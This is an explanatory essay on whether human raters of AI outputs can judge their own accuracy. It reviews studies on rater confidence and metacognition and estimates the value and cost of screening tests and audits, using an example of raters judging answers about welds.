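The AI rater's confidence, not the human raters', decided which sentences went to people. On the 280 sentences out of 1,918 where the AI rater was least sure, it was right 60.5 percent of the time. The majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3 percent of the time on those sentences, compared with 80.6 percent on the full set. A qualification test made of typical sentences would therefore have overestimated how well people do on the sentences they are given.

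None of these three projects appears to have scored raters on their confidence. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, give some idea of how typical this is. They used a language model to collect details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers described the raters' expertise for 86.5 percent of the tasks, but mentioned training for only 18.7 percent, even though practice rounds count as training. (Some researchers may train their raters without saying so.)

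The survey has a category for screening crowd workers, but it covers anything from a knowledge test to a minimum approval rating on the recruitment site. Researchers who report screening may only have excluded people with bad ratings from earlier jobs. None of the survey's 26 categories concerns raters' confidence. Some researchers may still record it, but its absence from the survey suggests that the field doesn't yet regard confidence as part of checking a rater.

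### Editors judging research ideas

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, did ask people how confident they were, on a task with no obvious answer key. They reduced 120 recently published management papers to short pitches that gave the question and the theory but left out methods, results and names. Each person read some of the pitches and rated the quality of each idea on a four-level scale. The researchers counted a rating as correct if it matched the standing of the journal that published the paper.

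The raters were 48 journal editors and editorial board members and 174 junior researchers. On average, the editors were right 36.2 percent of the time and the junior researchers 31.7 percent; guessing would give 25 percent. After each pitch, both groups rated their confidence and their familiarity with the topic from 1 to 5.

Confidence was barely correlated with correctness. The correlation was 0.056 over the editors' 384 ratings, which is not significantly different from zero, and 0.095 over the junior researchers' 2,530. When confidence was one standard deviation higher, the chance that a rating was correct was roughly 3 percentage points higher for editors and about 4 points higher for junior researchers. The editors' familiarity was also barely correlated with correctness, at 0.013.

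The pharmacist's employer could find this alarming. These people were working in their own field, and many had spent years deciding which papers deserve publication. If their confidence is such a poor guide to whether they are right, the pharmacist's confidence in her judgments about welds can hardly be a better one.

That conclusion goes too far, though, because the figures don't measure any individual's metacognitive ability. They pool the ratings of many people who use the scale differently. Suppose two raters each get half their pitches right. One gives a confidence of 4 when she is right and 3 when she is wrong, and the other gives 2 and 1. Each separates her right answers from her wrong ones perfectly, yet the correlation over their pooled ratings is only 0.45. Pooling can also create a correlation when no individual can tell their right answers from their wrong ones, if the people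 who are generally more confident are also generally more accurate.

Separate scores for each editor wouldn't have been much use, because each rated only eight pitches and got about three right. Even the editors' pooled figure is uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction, so it isn't evidence that editors are worse than juniors at knowing when they are right.

Both groups also did so little better than guessing that even perfect metacognitive efficiency would have produced only a weak correlation.

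The answer key is debatable too. An editor may be confident, and right, that an idea is excellent even though the paper ended up in a minor journal because its data were poor. The editors agreed moderately well on which ideas were better but hardly at all on their exact level, so requiring an exact match is a harsh standard that treats a near miss like a complete misjudgment. All the pitches came from papers in academic journals, so the study didn't directly test how people judge AI outputs.

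Gong and colleagues had much better results from small language models that they trained on past papers and the standing of the journals that published them. In all eight social sciences tested, the models were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Averaged across fields and models, the most confident tenth of predictions were right 94.6 percent of the time. But the comparison with the editors is uneven, because the models had learned from thousands of examples scored the same way as the test, while the editors had only their experience.

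### Solving logic problems with an AI system

A rater who reads a fluent AI answer has to judge both the answer and how well she understands it. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, put 246 people in a similar position. Participants used ChatGPT to solve 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. For each problem, they had to send ChatGPT at least one message, then give their own final answer and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

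Participants in the study by Fernandes and colleagues solved 13.0 problems on average but estimated that they had solved 16.5. An earlier sample of 3,543 people who worked without AI averaged 9.5. The gain over the earlier sample and the overestimate are both about 3.5 points, though the paper's summary rounds the gain to three and the overestimate to four.

Part of the overestimate may have come from overrating ChatGPT, which averaged 13.7 on the same problems without human help. The 59 participants who scored 14 thought on average that they had solved 17.4 and that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7. If people mostly adopt an AI system's answers, their confidence in themselves will largely be confidence in the system, which a qualification test with no AI output would not measure.

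Participants who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores by more, though the correlation was weak (0.21, or about 4 percent shared variance). They were also a little more confident but didn't score higher. An employer might prefer raters who understand how AI systems work, but this result is slight evidence against assuming that those raters will be more cautious about the output.

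The overestimate is a metacognitive bias, which an employer could correct for. Participants' low sensitivity is the bigger concern. Their average confidence was 82 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. The area under the type 2 ROC curve averaged 0.62, where 0.5 is chance, and was no better than chance for 36 people.

Those 36 may have scored low by chance. A typical participant made only seven mistakes, and with so few, chance alone would spread people's scores by about 0.13 even if everyone had the same sensitivity. The actual spread was 0.11. If everyone's true area were 0.62, roughly 40 people would still score at or below 0.5. The experiment therefore shows that sensitivity was low on average, but it provides no evidence that some participants had more of it than others, so it doesn't support a screening test that would reject those 36.

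For the same reason, the lack of a measured relationship between sensitivity and knowledge of AI is weak evidence that none exists. With scores this noisy, only a very strong relationship would show up.

In a second study of 452 people, some of whom worked without AI for comparison, Fernandes and colleagues paid participants for judging their own performance accurately. The overall pattern was the same. Payment evidently doesn't remove the problem, which matters for an employer who might try a bonus before a test.

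### What a screening score is worth

Suppose an employer does build a proper metacognition test, and that metacognitive ability on the test and in the target field truly correlate at 0.4. The test has a reliability of 0.5. Noise shrinks the correlation by the square root of the reliability, so the test score correlates with ability in the target field at:

0.4 × √0.5 = 0.28

This is also the test's predictive validity if performance on the job depends on nothing but that ability, which is generous.

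If scores follow a bell curve and an employer hires the top fifth of candidates, those hired will average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean on the test. The correlation between test scores and ability in the target field is 0.28, so their ability in that field will average 1.4 × 0.28, or 0.4 standard deviations above the mean. If the employer hires the top half instead, 59 percent of those hired will also be in the top half for ability in the target field.

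The table shows results for different values of both assumptions. The first number in each cell is the gain from hiring the top fifth on the test, in standard deviations of ability in the target field. The second is the percentage of the top half on the test who are also in the top half in that field.

| True correlation | Reliability 0.2 | Reliability 0.5 | Reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.13; 53% | 0.20; 55% | 0.25; 56% |
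| 0.4 | 0.25; 56% | 0.40; 59% | 0.50; 62% |
| 0.6 | 0.38; 59% | 0.59; 64% | 0.75; 68% |

By the standard formula for test length, each step to the right requires four times as many questions. Each step down requires either questions that resemble the work more closely or metacognition that is more general than it seems to be. Doubling the true correlation helps as much as quadrupling the reliability, so an employer with a limited budget should usually improve the questions before adding more.

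A reliability of 0.5 also requires a long test. Rahnev found a between-day reliability of 0.42 with 400 trials, so a test would need about 550 questions to reach 0.5. At half a minute each, these would take more than four and a half hours. An employer who hires one candidate in five would use nearly 23 hours of candidates' time per hire.

Whether a gain of 0.4 standard deviations is worth that depends on its effect on the work. Suppose metacognitive efficiency in the target field averages 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Hiring the top fifth would then raise the average to 0.9. Suppose also that each rater gives 100 verdicts on two-option questions about welds, and that the employer sends the 30 least confident verdicts to a metallurgist, who corrects any mistakes. A rater who knows little about welding has a d' of 0.3, as the pharmacist did earlier, and one who knows a fair amount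 has a d' of 1.5.

| Rater | Mistakes in 100 verdicts | Mistakes left after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Knows little, average efficiency | 44.0 | 29.7 |
| Knows little, hired for efficiency | 44.0 | 29.6 |
| Knows a fair amount, average efficiency | 22.7 | 11.6 |
| Knows a fair amount, hired for efficiency | 22.7 | 11.0 |

The testing removes about half a mistake per hundred verdicts among raters who know the subject, and practically none among those who don't. Replacing a rater who doesn't know the subject with one who does removes 18 mistakes per hundred. The efficiency figures are invented, but even if the gain in efficiency were twice as large, knowledge of welding would matter far more.

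### General tests, field tests and audits

An employer can test candidates on general material, test them on the field they will work in, or check their verdicts once they have started. The general test is the cheapest to organize, but it is the least informative about how well candidates will judge AI outputs in a technical field such as welding.

A general test can use questions with known answers on any subject, and the employer can reuse it for every job. To measure metacognition, it must include a confidence rating after each answer and be hard enough that candidates make plenty of mistakes. Candidates who reach the usual pass mark of 80 or 85 percent make too few, so an employer who also wants to know how well candidates know the material should score that separately.

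A general test might do better if it deliberately included subjects the candidate doesn't know. If the pharmacist answers 100 questions about medicines and 100 about welds, at the levels of accuracy assumed earlier, she will make 7 mistakes on the first set and 44 on the second. If she simply gives every answer about welds a low rating, her low ratings will cover 44 of her 51 mistakes. A test on medicines alone can't detect this useful kind of self-knowledge, though an employer could get much of the same benefit by reading her CV.

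A test in the target field needs a specialist to write the questions, or at least to check them. Each field also needs its own test, which is a lot of work if the AI system answers questions about everything. Language models can reduce the work. Mondal and colleagues used one to write questions about the content of their 20 papers, and people who reviewed a sample judged about nine in ten to be well formed and suitable for teaching. A specialist would still have to confirm the answers.

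In return, a field test is much more closely linked to the job. If ability on a welding test correlates at 0.9 with ability on real welding questions, scores on a 100-question test with a reliability of 0.23 would correlate at 0.43 with ability on the real questions. A general test with a true correlation of 0.4 couldn't reach 0.43 with any number of questions. The field test also shows who knows something about welding, which matters more than anything else in the example above.

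The evidence that field questions work better in practice is thin. In the study by Hemming and colleagues, questions from outside the experts' field did about as well as relevant ones for setting weights, and Gadiraju found only a modest gain from self-assessment on the same task. Still, nobody has shown that general questions are better, and a test with field questions at least checks for knowledge.

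If people will rate only the items an AI rater is unsure about, the test should use only such items. It should also present them as they appear in the work, with fluent AI answers, some of them wrong. Fernandes and colleagues' results suggest that people may misjudge the system as much as they misjudge themselves, and only a test that includes AI output can detect this.

An audit avoids the question of transfer because it measures raters on the work itself. The employer samples verdicts that raters have already given, has a specialist judge the same items independently, and compares the raters' confidence when they were right with their confidence when they were wrong. An audit also reflects the habits raters have after a few weeks on the job, which a test given before they start can't anticipate. *Human-AI Complementarity* shows that as raters gained practice, AI assistance that had improved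 their accuracy stopped doing so, and some forms of it began to make them less accurate.

Auditing a rater's verdicts takes specialist time. The rater in the table who knows a fair amount about welding and has average efficiency is right on 83 percent of her more confident verdicts and 63 percent of the rest. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, an employer would need to audit about 180 of her verdicts chosen at random, or about 140 if half come from each group. At ten minutes each, 140 verdicts would take a metallurgist about 23 hours. Candidates spent about the same total time on the general test for each person hired, but a metallurgist's time costs more.

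But an employer may not need to know this about each rater. To decide whether to trust high-confidence verdicts about welds at all, the employer need only audit ten verdicts from each of 20 raters and pool the results. Subtracting each rater's average confidence before pooling would keep differences in how raters use the scale from hiding a link between confidence and accuracy. The pooled result can't show whom to hire, but it can show that confidence doesn't track accuracy in a given subject. The employer can then stop relying on confidence in that subject and send those questions to specialists.

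Audits depend on specialists who can establish the right answer. A laboratory can examine the cracked weld's fracture surface for signs of hydrogen damage. But a second editor would have been almost no use for auditing ratings of the research pitches, because the editors hardly agreed on which level an idea deserved.
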